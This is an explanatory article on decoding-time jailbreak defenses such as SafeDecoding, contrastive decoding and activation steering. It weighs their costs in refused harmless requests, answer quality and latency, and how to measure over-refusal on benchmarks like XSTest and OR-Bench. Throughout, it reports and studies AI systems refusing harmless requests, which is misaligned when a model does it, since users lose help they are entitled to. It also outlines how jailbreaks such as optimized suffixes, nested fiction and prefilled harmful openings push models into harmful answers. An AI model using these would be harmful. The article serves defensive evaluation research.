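# What Decoding-Time Safety Defenses Cost: Refused Harmless Requests, Lower Quality and Slower Responses

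## What decoding-time defenses do and what they can cost

A decoding-time defense acts while a large language model, a neural network that writes text by predicting it piece by piece, is producing an answer. It changes how the model chooses its next words, or the internal calculation behind that choice, without changing the weights of the model that serves users. The aim is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts built to make a model give a harmful answer that its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play, and others add a string of odd characters that an optimization program found by trial and error.

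Developers like these safeguards because adding one takes much less work than retraining a model. *SoK* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists 63 distinct jailbreak defenses of all kinds. But a decoding-time defense runs inside the loop that generates every answer, so it also affects harmless requests, such as help with a spreadsheet. It can make the model refuse these requests, write or reason worse, use more computation, or take longer to respond. The cause of each problem depends on how the loop works.

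### How a model generates an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is often a single token, while a rare one may be split into several. The network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to one, and a decoding strategy then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, top-k sampling draws at random from the k most probable, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities together reach p. The model adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit.

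A forward pass is one run of the network. The first pass, called prefill, processes the whole prompt and yields the probabilities for the first token of the answer. The software stores intermediate results from prefill, so each later pass processes only the newest token. An answer of 300 tokens therefore takes one large pass and 299 small ones. A defense that adds text to the prompt makes the large pass longer, and the user waits for that pass before seeing anything. A defense that runs a second pass for every token adds work throughout the answer. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stored results in this way when they compared the speed of several defenses in *TERM*.

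### Why the first few tokens matter

*SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) examined the probabilities that Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023, assigned to the first token of its response to a jailbreak with an optimized suffix. "Sure" was by far the most likely, but "I", "Sorry" and "As", which begin refusals such as "I cannot" and "As an AI", were still among the top candidates. The attack had made refusal less likely than compliance but had not eliminated it.

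The rest of a model's answer tends to follow from its opening words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in the Llama 2 and Gemma models of the time in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Given 330 harmful instructions, the safety-trained versions opened with a stock refusal phrase in about 96% of cases. The researchers also tested the base versions, which had no safety training, with and without a refusal opening inserted for them to continue. Llama 2's base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions without one, and to 2.1% when its answer had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma's base model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0% with a refusal opening. When the researchers instead supplied the first words of a harmful answer, the safety-trained models continued it more often as the supplied text grew, from almost never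 to over half the time.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data. People who write example answers rarely begin to help with a crime and then stop. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for the answers it generates itself, and a model that has learned to start with a refusal hardly ever generates a harmful opening. Training therefore changes the opening of an answer but leaves the later tokens mostly unchanged.

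Newer work qualifies the finding. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a training scheme that suppresses unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method, averaged over three models. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that models' internal activations indicate whether a text is harmful even deep into an answer, and more clearly as the answer grows. This signal can be read by inserting the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn and examining the activations there. So the opening often determines whether an answer is safe, but more so in models from 2023 than in models whose safety training reaches later tokens.

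### Four families of defense

The oldest family of decoding-time defenses in regular use, which includes SafeDecoding, relies on a safety expert. This is a second model, usually a copy of the main model, tuned to refuse harmful requests. At each step where the defense acts, both models compute next-token probabilities, and a formula shifts the main model's probabilities toward the expert's.

Contrastive decoding can use a single model by running it with two different prompts. In *ROSE Doesn't Do That*, Zhong, Ding and colleagues (2024) run the model once with a normal, safety-minded system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) and once with a "reverse" prompt that invites bad behavior. They subtract a multiple of the second set of logits from the first, which lowers the scores of tokens that the reverse prompt favors. This requires no training, but every token needs two forward passes.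 A related method, Self-CD, compares the model with and without extra emphasis on safety in its prompt, and aims to reduce unnecessary refusals.

Other defenses score possible outputs, or search among them, before committing to one. According to *TrajGuard* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), ShieldHead attaches a small extra component to the model that rates each candidate token and discards the risky ones. *RAIN* (2023) instead searches a tree of short token sequences, letting the model go back and try another branch without changing its weights. *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) gives an algorithm that generates several continuations at a time. It gives a fixed penalty to those that fail a safety test, scores the others on how well they do the task, and keeps the best few for the next round. If none passes, the algorithm generates a new batch,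 up to a set number of attempts.

Activation steering changes a language model's hidden state, a list of numbers that each layer updates. Researchers can often find a direction in those numbers that is associated with refusing, and adding it during generation makes refusal more likely. A fixed addition would affect every request, so later methods make steering conditional. CAST steers only when the input meets a test, and AdaSteer adjusts the strength to each prompt. Dang and colleagues' method, TERM, tracks how widely the model spreads its attention over the text and compares that with a baseline from the same prompt. When the gap persists, TERM shrinks or reverses one layer's update instead of adding a fixed direction.

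### SafeDecoding step by step

SafeDecoding is a good example to follow closely, because its rule fits on one line and later researchers have tested it on newer models.

Xu and colleagues first build the expert. They collect 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, have the original model answer each one twice, and use GPT-4 to keep only the answers that clearly refuse, which leaves at most 72 examples. They then fine-tune on these with LoRA, a technique that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, which takes under a minute. They use the model's own refusals because public fine-tuning data would shift the expert's vocabulary away from the original's, and mixing the two models could then produce ungrammatical or meaningless tokens.

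Given a user's prompt, the original model and the expert model each rank candidates for the next token. SafeDecoding takes the top k from each list and keeps the tokens that appear in both, raising k until the shared set holds at least c tokens. Xu and colleagues set c = 5. The original model's list should supply fluent and varied answers, and the expert's list should supply safe ones.

For each token in the shared set, the method then computes a new value:

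P = p + α(p′ − p)

Here p is the original model's probability for the token, p′ is the expert's, and α is the mixing strength. Setting α = 0 gives the original model's probability, and α = 1 gives the expert's. Xu and colleagues use α = 3, so the rule becomes P = 3p′ − 2p, which exaggerates any difference between the two models' probabilities. A final step rescales the values so that they add up to one.

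The numbers below are invented, to show the rule at work on the first token of an answer to a jailbreak.

| Shared token | Original model, p | Safety expert, p′ | P at α = 3, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.80 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| I | 0.05 | 0.60 | 1.70 |
| Here | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Sorry | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| As | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.14 |

"Sure" falls from first place to last, and "I" moves to first. The negative values cause no problem under greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used, because it simply picks the token with the largest value. A version that samples at random has to set them to zero, or close to it, before sampling.

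The same arithmetic can cause the model to refuse a harmless prompt. Suppose someone asks how to kill a Python process. The original model gives "To" a probability of 0.55 and "I" 0.02, while the expert, which is more prone to refuse because of the word "kill", gives them 0.45 and 0.25. The expert alone would still begin with "To" and answer. At α = 3, though, "To" scores 0.25 and "I" scores 0.71, so the response is likely to begin "I cannot". Xu and colleagues argue that both models will respond positively to harmless requests, so mixing them changes little. How often the method refuses such requests depends largely on how often that holds, and their own tests give some reason to doubt it. Used alone, the Vicuna expert tended to refuse harmless prompts as well, and it scored about half as much as the original on MT-Bench, a graded test of following instructions.

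SafeDecoding applies the rule only to the first m tokens, with m = 2, and then the original model continues alone with normal decoding. Xu and colleagues stop there because applying the rule at every step could make answers overly conservative and less helpful to ordinary users. It would also take a lot of computation, since two models would have to run for every token. They judged two tokens enough because earlier work on jailbreaks had shown that an attacker only needs to get the model to open with a "yes". When they varied the settings on Vicuna, attack success stopped falling at about α = 3 and m = 2, and at c = 7, which is slightly above their default for c.

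On Vicuna, SafeDecoding cut the attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain a harmful answer, from 100% to 4% for one optimized-suffix attack and from 88% to 0% for another automated attack. MT-Bench scores reportedly fell by only about 1%, and each token took 7% more time. Applying the defense to only the first two tokens is not always enough. In 31 of 250 responses, the model began by refusing and then went along with the request. The defense also looks weaker on a newer model. Mia and colleagues tried nine attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, and SafeDecoding roughly halved the average success rate, from 34% to 17.6%. It did not help against DeepInception, which hides the request in nested fictional scenes (42% without the defense, 44% with it).

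### The four costs

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it sounds dangerous. Lower quality means the model answers, but the answer is vaguer, clumsier or wrong. Whoever runs the model needs extra computation for additional forward passes, longer prompts or a second model kept in memory. Delay is the extra time users wait for the first words and then for the rest of the answer.

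Extra computation and delay are easy to confuse. Running two forward passes side by side on spare hardware doubles the computation but may hardly slow the response. A search that must score a batch of continuations before showing any of them delays the first words, however fast the hardware is. Refusals complicate the comparison because they are short, so a defense that replaces long answers with one-line refusals will look fast and seem to use little computation.

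Mia and colleagues observed something similar with SafeDecoding. They ran it on two models with 250 prompts from XSTest that sound dangerous but are harmless, and had GPT-5-mini grade the answers. They counted partial refusals as refusals. The quality score averages relevance, response quality and helpfulness. The response time includes about nine seconds for Qwen3.5-4B, one of the two models, to choose tools, even when the other model writes the answer.

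| | Llama-3.1-8B, no defense | Llama-3.1-8B, SafeDecoding | Qwen3.5-4B, no defense | Qwen3.5-4B, SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts refused | 8.0% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 15.6% |
| Quality score | 76.0% | 75.2% | 76.4% | 57.1% |
| Response time | 13.6 s | 14.6 s | 72.4 s | 32.0 s |
| Tokens used | 298 | 307 | 2,286 | 610 |

The defense did little harm on Llama, where refusals fell by four prompts. On Qwen it raised refusals from 6 prompts to 39 and lowered the quality score by 19 points. It also made Qwen's responses faster, but mostly because the model reasoned less. Qwen3.5-4B normally reasons before answering, and it used about 1,020 tokens per prompt for this without the defense and 11 with it. Mia and colleagues do not isolate the cause. A likely one is that the two steered tokens began an answer at the point where the model would otherwise have started to reason.

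The refusals explain only part of the lost quality. The response-quality part of the score fell by 27 points, while Qwen refused only an additional 13% of the prompts. Even if each new refusal had replaced a perfect answer with a worthless one, that would account for about half of the drop, so the answers Qwen did give must have been worse too.

Defenses that alter every token show the opposite pattern. Dang and colleagues found that Self-CD hardly changed how often Llama-3.1-8B refused harmless requests (6.3%, against 5.6% with no defense). But when a judge compared the model's answers to ordinary instructions with and without Self-CD, the Self-CD answers won 2.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. ROSE's answers won 2.8% of the time, although Zhong and colleagues had reported a gain on the same benchmark with older models. TERM did well on both refusals and the judge's comparison,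 but it lowered accuracy on grade-school math problems by 2.7 points with Llama and 3.8 points with Qwen2.5-7B.

A defense can sometimes reduce false alarms by accepting a longer delay. TrajGuard, built by Liu and colleagues, watches the model's hidden states as tokens arrive. When a risk score stays high for three steps in a row, it pauses and asks the same model, in a separate prompt, whether the text so far is harmful. In Liu and colleagues' tests on Vicuna-7B, TrajGuard without this check added only 0.8 milliseconds per answer but raised false alarms on harmless prompts by 18.4 points. With the check, it added 190 milliseconds and raised false alarms by 1 point. Running the check every 40 tokens, without watching the hidden states, also raised false alarms by 1 point but added 750 milliseconds.

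## How to test whether a defense refuses harmless requests

A defense can do well on ordinary tests of usefulness and still refuse many harmless requests. An, Zhu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatic Pseudo-Harmful Prompt Generation for Evaluating False Refusals in Large Language Models* that most work on jailbreak defenses checks usefulness on open conversation, math or coding, where models seldom refuse anything.

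The test needs harmless prompts that look dangerous. The tester runs the model on the same prompts with and without the defense, decides which answers count as refusals, and compares the two answers to each prompt. The choice of prompts and the scoring rule can each change the result by more than the defense does.

### Choosing the prompts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 handwritten safe questions, 25 for each of ten ways a harmless request can resemble a dangerous one. Some use a word with two meanings (executing a plan) or a figure of speech (killing time). Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime, or a fictional character's private details. The researchers also made 200 unsafe counterparts by changing the safe questions as little as they could, so that killing a Python process becomes killing a person. The counterparts help identify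 models that rarely refuse safe questions only because they rarely refuse anything. Mistral's 7B model of 2023, run without a safety prompt, refused only 1.6% of the safe questions in whole or in part, but also refused only 36% of the unsafe ones. The unsafe questions ask for harmful help directly, so they cannot show whether a defense stops jailbreaks.

XSTest questions are short, in English, and asked one at a time. Röttger and colleagues warn that the test can reveal a weakness but cannot prove that a model handles other harmless requests well. One type of question can also account for most of the refusals. GPT-4 fully refused 16 of the 250 harmless questions, and 13 of those 16 asked for private details of fictional characters, such as James Bond's social security number.

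The set is easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) note in *OR-Bench* that Llama-3-70B answers nearly all of it. An easy set is still useful for testing defenses, because the refusals that a defense adds stand out. For example, SafeDecoding raised Qwen3.5-4B's refusals on these prompts from 6 to 39.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), who also proposed Self-CD, introduced OKTest in *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models*. They compiled more than a thousand sensitive words, had GPT-4 write safe questions containing them, and checked the results by hand. The set has 300 test questions and 50 held-out questions. It mainly measures how a model reacts to alarming words, and some of its questions make little sense for a chatbot. An and colleagues cite one that asks the model to pass a jigger, a bartender's measuring cup.

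OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 prompts. Cui and colleagues had Mixtral, an open model with few safety restrictions, write about 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories and rewrite each one into five milder prompts. Three other models then voted on whether each prompt was safe. When they flagged a prompt as unsafe, a lightly restricted model answered it, and the prompt stayed in the benchmark if the answer was harmless. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that passed this moderation are harmful.

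Most papers use OR-Bench-Hard, a subset of about 1,000 prompts that Cui and colleagues drew from those that at least three large models had refused. They warn that this selection inflates refusal rates and that the full set is closer to normal use. Claude 3 Opus refused 9% of the full set and 91% of the hard subset. The hard subset probably also has a higher share of harmful prompts that the moderators mistakenly passed as harmless, since several models will refuse a prompt that really is harmful. Some prompts are not clearly harmless, such as a question about making street art "while avoiding legal consequences".

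An and colleagues built PHTest to deal with that ambiguity. Their program writes a prompt token by token, favoring tokens that keep the prompt fluent and make a chosen model more likely to give its stock refusal. They limit the preference for refusal, because prompts that trigger refusal too strongly tend to be harmful. After GPT-4 removed incoherent prompts, the researchers labeled the rest by hand. They call a prompt harmless if the user's intention would be innocent in most cases, and controversial if its harmfulness depends on how harm is defined or there is a real chance of bad intent. The set has 2,069 harmless prompts and 1,191 controversial ones.

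The labels matter because refusing a controversial prompt may be a developer's policy, while refusing a harmless one is an error. On XSTest, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet seemed no better than the older Claude 2.1. But on PHTest's harmless prompts, Claude 2.1 refused 70%, Haiku 44% and Sonnet 34%. Refusals of its controversial prompts fell less, from 87% for Claude 2.1 to 69% for Haiku and 62% for Sonnet. The program that generated PHTest's prompts targeted Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models, so An and colleagues caution that the set may be harder for those models than for others.

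All of these sets use single prompts. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Over-Refusal*, extended the XSTest design to 340 safe and 240 unsafe prompts, and added 30 scenarios of 20 prompts each, such as an ethics course that debates hard cases. Each scenario prompt is safe in its setting, though often not outside it. DeepSeek-R1 fully or partly refused 3.9% of the single prompts, but averaged only a little over 60% full compliance on the scenarios. Part of that drop may come from the procedure, which gives the model the scenario with the first prompt only and includes just the last four responses in later turns. By turn 20, the model may have good reason to refuse a request because the scenario that made it harmless is no longer in the context.

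*EVOREFUSE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses evolutionary optimization to find harmless instructions that models refuse. It argues that writing such prompts by hand does not scale and that rewriting harmful prompts gives too little variety. Prompts found by such a search are useful for locating weaknesses, but the refusal rate on them depends on how intensively the search optimized for refusals and does not directly show how often users will be refused.

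Llama-3-8B, with no defense, shows how far the choice of prompts drives the result.

| Prompt set | Refused with no defense | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| XSTest, safe prompts | 5.2% | *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) |
| OR-Bench, all 80,000 | 6.8% | Cui and colleagues |
| OKTest | 25.3% | *Please refuse to answer me!* |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 69.3% | Cui and colleagues |

A refusal rate therefore means little without the exact name of the test set, and "OR-Bench" alone is not specific enough. A sensible minimum is one easy set, one hard set and a sample of harmless requests from the service that will use the defense. The service's operators care most about those requests, and no public set contains them.

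### Running the model twice

The runs with and without the defense should differ only in the defense, so both need the same system prompt. If only the defended run has a safety instruction, the test measures the combined effect of the instruction and the defense. Röttger and colleagues found that with its original safety-minded system prompt, Llama 2 70B fully or partially refused 59.6% of the safe questions in their test, compared with 29.6% without that prompt.

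Greedy decoding removes most of the random variation between runs. If the service samples its answers, the tester should repeat both runs at the service's own settings. Cui and colleagues found that temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, made little difference: on the hard subset, Llama 2 7B refused 87.4% of prompts at temperature 0 and 85.5% at temperature 1. The length limit should also be long enough for answers to finish, because a short limit can cut off an answer after its disclaimer and before its help. With a reasoning model, the tester should also record whether reasoning was on. *Please refuse to answer me!* gives results for Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode off, so they don't show what happens when a defense interferes with the start of the reasoning, as SafeDecoding appeared to do in Mia and colleagues' test.

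Small errors in preparing the inputs can change the measured refusal rate more than the defense does. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard classifiers that screen requests before they reach a model that handles images and text. These guards are not decoding-time defenses, but measuring their false alarms raises the same problems. The harmless prompts in OR-Bench-Hard are sorted by category, so the first hundred cover only two of the ten categories. The researchers drew a balanced sample instead, but at first they left each request in the text field beside the image that contained it. One guard then blocked 74% of the harmless images. It blocked none when they removed the text, as they did in the rest of the experiment.

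The tester should also choose settings, such as the mixing strength, using different prompts from those in the final comparison. Otherwise the reported refusal rate comes from a setting that was chosen because it happened to suit those prompts.

### Deciding what counts as a refusal

Refusal-phrase matching takes the least computation of these rules. It counts an answer as a refusal when the answer contains a listed phrase. Röttger and colleagues look only at the beginning of the answer, for openings such as "sorry", "I cannot" and "as an AI". Their list wrongly counted a GPT-4 answer as a refusal when it explained how to dispose of a dead hamster, because it began by saying it was sorry to hear about the pet. The list in OR-Bench includes "It's important to note" and "I understand", which can begin a helpful answer.

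An LLM judge reads the whole answer and can classify it as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In Röttger and colleagues' scheme, full compliance is any direct attempt to answer, however inaccurate. Full refusal includes answers that only suggest something else to do. Partial refusal mixes the two, as when a model declines to promote killing time at an airport and then lists ways to pass the time there. Three of the researchers also labeled the answers, which came from 2023 models, by hand, and these labels can be used to check the automatic rules.

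| Model, 250 safe prompts | People: full refusal | People: partial refusal | Phrase matching | GPT-4 as judge, full and partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, original system prompt | 38.0% | 21.6% | 48.4% | 36.0% |
| Llama 2 70B, no system prompt | 14.0% | 15.6% | 26.8% | 16.0% |
| Mistral 7B, safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 15.2% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2.0% | 13.2% | 6.4% |

All the methods rank the models in the same order, but the refusal rates they report differ widely. The judge missed most of the partial refusals. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, it reported 5.6% partial refusals, while people found 21.6%. Phrase matching cannot tell full from partial refusals, and it counted more refusals for GPT-4 than people did.

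The errors do not always go in the same direction. Cui and colleagues compared phrase matching with a GPT-4 judge on six models, and phrase matching found fewer refusals on each one, by 0.2 to 5.5 points. One reason they give is that a model may call a question toxic and offer a safer alternative without using a listed phrase. To save money, they used phrase matching on all 80,000 prompts and the judge only on the hard subset, so the two OR-Bench rates for Llama-3-8B in the earlier table also come from slightly different methods.

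Testers need to decide whether to count partial refusals before they see the results. For Llama 2 with its system prompt, the over-refusal rate is 38% by hand count without them and nearly 60% with them. Mia and colleagues included them, as did Cui and colleagues. Studies also define partial refusals differently. Yuan and colleagues count it as a partial refusal when a model says it does not know Harry Potter's passport number, while Röttger and colleagues accept answers that reject such questions as meaningless. It is safest to report full and partial refusals separately, so that readers can choose whether to combine them.

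Whatever the rule, someone should label a random sample of answers by hand, without knowing which run produced them, and publish how well the automatic scores agree with the hand labels. Zhang and colleagues did this for GPT-5-mini and report a kappa of 0.79 on refusals. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect. A second judge was consistently more lenient but ranked the tested conditions in the same order for every guard.

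### One defense, two very different rates

One published comparison shows how much a measured refusal rate depends on the scoring method. *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Zhu and Cheng, 2025) proposes SSD, a defense in which a small safety-tuned model drafts tokens for a larger one. The paper compares over-refusal on XSTest for SSD, SafeDecoding and Deep-Align, a version of the model retrained to recover from harmful openings. The tests used Llama 2 7B, already an old model at the time, and scored each defense with both an LLM judge and phrase matching. The counts below are calculated from the paper's percentages and XSTest's 250 safe prompts.

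| Llama 2 7B with | LLM judge | Phrase matching | Answers counted as refusals, judge / phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 20.0% | 26.8% | 50 / 67 |
| SSD | 20.8% | 30.4% | 52 / 76 |
| SafeDecoding | 28.4% | 65.6% | 71 / 164 |
| Deep-Align | 29.6% | 49.2% | 74 / 123 |

The judge counts 50 refusals from the undefended model and 71 from SafeDecoding, which puts SafeDecoding level with Deep-Align. Phrase matching counts 67 and 164, which makes SafeDecoding by far the worst of the four. At least 93 of SafeDecoding's answers and at least 17 of the undefended model's contain a listed phrase but are answers the judge did not count as refusals.

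Wang and colleagues do not explain the gap. It probably arises because many SafeDecoding answers open with a disclaimer and then help. Llama 2 models were already prone to this, as the airport example shows. SafeDecoding would make it more common because it steers only the first two tokens. The original model could then switch from refusing to helping, as it sometimes did on jailbreak prompts, and a harmless request would get a useful answer that starts with an unnecessary apology.

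This is an inference, and the judge's figure may also be wrong. If this judge misses partial refusals, as GPT-4 did for Röttger and colleagues, 28.4% understates the total share of full and partial refusals. Reading the answers on which the two rules disagree, roughly a hundred short texts for SafeDecoding, would settle this. Until someone does, readers can learn little about how SafeDecoding affects users of this model from a paper that reports only one of the two numbers.

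### How much 250 prompts can show

In Mia and colleagues' test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 20 of XSTest's 250 safe prompts (8.0%) without SafeDecoding and 16 (6.4%) with it. Another sample of 250 harmless prompts would have given somewhat different counts, and a 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. The Wilson method, which suits small percentages, gives an interval of 5.2% to 12.0% for 20 refusals and 4.0% to 10.1% for 16.

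The overlapping intervals don't settle whether the defense made a difference, because both runs used the same prompts, and some prompts are more likely than others to draw a refusal from any version of the model. A paired test removes this variation by using only the prompts that one run refused and the other answered. The split below is invented, but it fits the published totals.

| | Refused with the defense | Answered with the defense |
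|---|---|---|
| Refused without the defense | 10 | 10 |
| Answered without the defense | 6 | 224 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the 16 prompts on which the two runs differed, leaving out the 10 that both refused and the 224 that both answered. The defense turned 10 refusals into answers and 6 answers into refusals. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 45% of the time. The refusal rate fell by an estimated 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 4.7 to a rise of 1.5.

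The real split could have been more lopsided. In the most extreme case, the defense turned four refusals into answers and changed nothing else. Four coin tosses all land on the same side 12.5% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold, so no split of these counts can show that SafeDecoding reduced refusals on this model. On Qwen3.5-4B, however, refusals rose from 6 to 39. Even if all six original refusals had become answers and the defense had added 39 new ones, chance would produce a split that uneven less than once in a million tries.

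Pairing can also reveal a difference that is unclear from separate intervals. Suppose a defense raises refusals from 20 to 28, and all eight changes are answers that became refusals. The two intervals, 5.2% to 12.0% and 7.9% to 15.7%, overlap, but the paired test gives a p-value of 0.008, which is strong evidence of a real rise. A paper should therefore publish the number of changes in each direction, because readers can't work it out from the two percentages.

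The p-value can fall below 5% only if at least six prompts change, all in the same direction. On XSTest's 250 prompts, six changes are 2.4 percentage points, so a single pair of runs can never establish a smaller effect. On PHTest's 2,069 harmless prompts, six changes are 0.3 points. In Wang and colleagues' table, the judge counted two extra refusals for SSD, which is well within chance. SafeDecoding's 21 extra refusals would be statistically significant unless about a hundred or more of the 250 prompts had changed in either direction.

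Testing many defenses on many models will also produce some differences by chance. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons. Zhang and colleagues found that adding their decoding step in front of a guard raised over-refusal in nine of ten combinations of guard and model, by 0.8 to 14.2 points. Six of the nine increases remained statistically significant after the correction.

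These calculations don't account for scoring errors. The interval around SafeDecoding's 28.4% is about 11 points wide, but changing the scoring rule moved that figure by 37 points.

### Reporting the total and the increase

Zhang and colleagues' experiment shows that a single over-refusal rate can mislead even when it is measured correctly, because the rate depends on both the model and the guard. With no guard, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 25.8% of their balanced OR-Bench-Hard sample, and InternVL3-8B refused 59.8%. With their decoding step and each of five guards in front of the model, total refusals ranged from 33% to 62% on Qwen and from 63% to 84% on InternVL3.

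The highest total refusal rate on Qwen is 62% and the lowest on InternVL3 is 63%, but the first is about 36 points higher than without a defense and the second only about 3 points higher. Someone who saw only the totals would think the two defenses raise refusals equally. If the report gave only the increases, a reader might choose the second system without learning that it refuses nearly two-thirds of these harmless prompts.

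Increases in the refusal rate also have less room to grow when the starting rate is high. A model that already refuses 60% of harmless prompts can add at most 40 points. On InternVL3, the worst guard added about 24 points, which is about 60% of the prompts the model used to answer. On Qwen, the worst guard added about 36 points, but that is only about half of the prompts Qwen used to answer. This share is worth reporting whenever the undefended rate is high.

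How often a defense intervenes can't replace either figure. The model would have refused some of the harmless prompts that the guards blocked, so its own refusals fell by 4.5 to 41 points when the guards blocked them first. A decoding-time defense overlaps with the model's existing refusals in the same way. If it steers 30% of harmless answers toward refusal, the refusal rate could rise by close to 30 points on a permissive model and by close to zero on one that was already refusing the same prompts.

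## How much decoding-time defenses raise refusals, and why

### How two answers become a refusal

Mixing in a safety expert can produce a refusal even when both models would have answered, as in the earlier example of killing a Python process. A simpler version of that example shows exactly when this happens. Suppose that only two first tokens matter, one that starts an answer and one that starts a refusal, with these invented probabilities:

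| First token | Main model, p | Safety expert, p′ | p + 3(p′ − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts an answer | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Starts a refusal | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Both models favor answering, but SafeDecoding's rule puts refusal far ahead.

The general condition is easier to see with margins. Let M be the main model's probability of starting an answer minus its probability of starting a refusal, and let M′ be the same margin for the expert. Here M is 0.60 and M′ is 0.20. The rule is linear, so the margins mix in the same way as the probabilities:

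mixed margin = M + α(M′ − M) = αM′ − (α − 1)M

The mixture refuses when this number is negative. If the main model leans toward answering, that happens when M′ is less than (α − 1)/α times M. At α = 3 the fraction is two thirds, so the expert needs a margin of at least 0.40 for the mixture to answer the Python question, but its margin is only 0.20. The fraction falls to one half at α = 2 and to zero at α = 1, where the mixture copies the expert. The mixture would answer the Python question at any mixing strength below 1.5.

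At α = 3, the expert can reduce the main model's margin by up to a third without changing the outcome. The largest drop that leaves the outcome unchanged is 0.30 for a margin of 0.90 and 0.05 for a margin of 0.15. New refusals should therefore cluster on prompts that the main model already came close to refusing.

Under the formula, a mixing strength of α = 1 is enough to produce a refusal when the main model would answer a jailbreak and the expert would refuse it. Raising α to 3 adds refusals only on prompts that the expert would also answer, but with a much smaller margin than the main model. Some of these prompts are jailbreaks and others are harmless questions with alarming words in them. The formula doesn't distinguish between the two, so separating them depends on the expert's margin falling further on the jailbreaks.

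The rule can also turn a refusal into an answer. If the main model's margin is −0.60 and the expert's is −0.20, each would refuse on its own, but the mixed margin is +0.60, so the mixture answers. That helps if the request was harmless but does damage if it was harmful.

Considering only two tokens is a simplification, because real models spread their probability over many openings and SafeDecoding also steers the second token. The condition can still be checked without generating or grading any answers. A tester can run both models once on each harmless prompt, record the first-token probabilities, and count the prompts on which the expert keeps less than two thirds of the main model's margin.

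### Sixteen defenses on two models

On real models, the effect on refusals ranges from large to none. In September 2026, Mia and colleagues compared 16 jailbreak defenses and an undefended baseline inside one fixed agent program with tools and a memory. Qwen3.5-4B chose the tools in every run, and either Qwen3.5-4B or Llama-3.1-8B wrote the final answer. The researchers measured refusals of harmless requests on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. To test resistance to jailbreaks, they ran nine attacks against Llama-3.1-8B for each of 50 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a widely used list. The table shows SafeDecoding beside some of the other defenses.

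| Defense | What it does | Harmless refused, Qwen3.5-4B | Harmless refused, Llama-3.1-8B | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 2.4% | 8.0% | 34.0% |
| SafeDecoding | Mixes in a safety expert | 15.6% | 6.4% | 17.6% |
| SafeProbing | Tests for signs of harm during generation | 7.6% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| JBShield | Changes safety-related activations | 39.6% | 87.6% | 3.6% |
| Self-Reminder | Adds safety instructions to the prompt | 4.8% | 22.0% | 6.4% |
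| ICD | Adds example refusals to the prompt | 7.6% | 7.2% | 20.2% |
| Goal Prioritization | Tells the model to put safety before helpfulness | 7.2% | 17.6% | 6.2% |
| Intention Analysis | Has the model work out the request's purpose first | 23.2% | 32.4% | 4.2% |

On Qwen, SafeDecoding added more refusals than three of the four prompt-based defenses in the table, which need no second model. On Llama, it added no refusals but stopped fewer attacks than most of the other defenses. SafeProbing let through less than a third as many jailbreaks as SafeDecoding at the same refusal rate, so stronger protection does not have to come with more refusals. JBShield blocked nearly every attack on Llama but also refused seven in eight harmless prompts. Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned refused all 250 harmless prompts on both models, which may be due to how the researchers configured them.

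### Why the cost depends on the model

Nine of the 16 defenses refused more harmless prompts on Llama-3.1-8B than on Qwen, three refused equally many, and four, including SafeDecoding, refused fewer, so Llama does not generally tolerate defenses better than Qwen.

The margin condition explains part of the difference between older and newer models. Llama 2, from 2023, refused many harmless prompts even without a defense, so it probably had small margins on many others. *DETAM* (Li, Jiang and Wei, 2025) found that SafeDecoding raised Llama 2's refusals on XSTest from 32.0% to 77.6%. The paper's own defense, which strengthens the model's attention to the core of a request, raised them to 66.4%. The jump with SafeDecoding is similar to the one Wang and colleagues measured by matching refusal phrases, so many of the added refusals may again be apologies followed by help. Llama-3.1-8B refuses far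 fewer harmless prompts to begin with, and SafeDecoding did not measurably increase its refusals.

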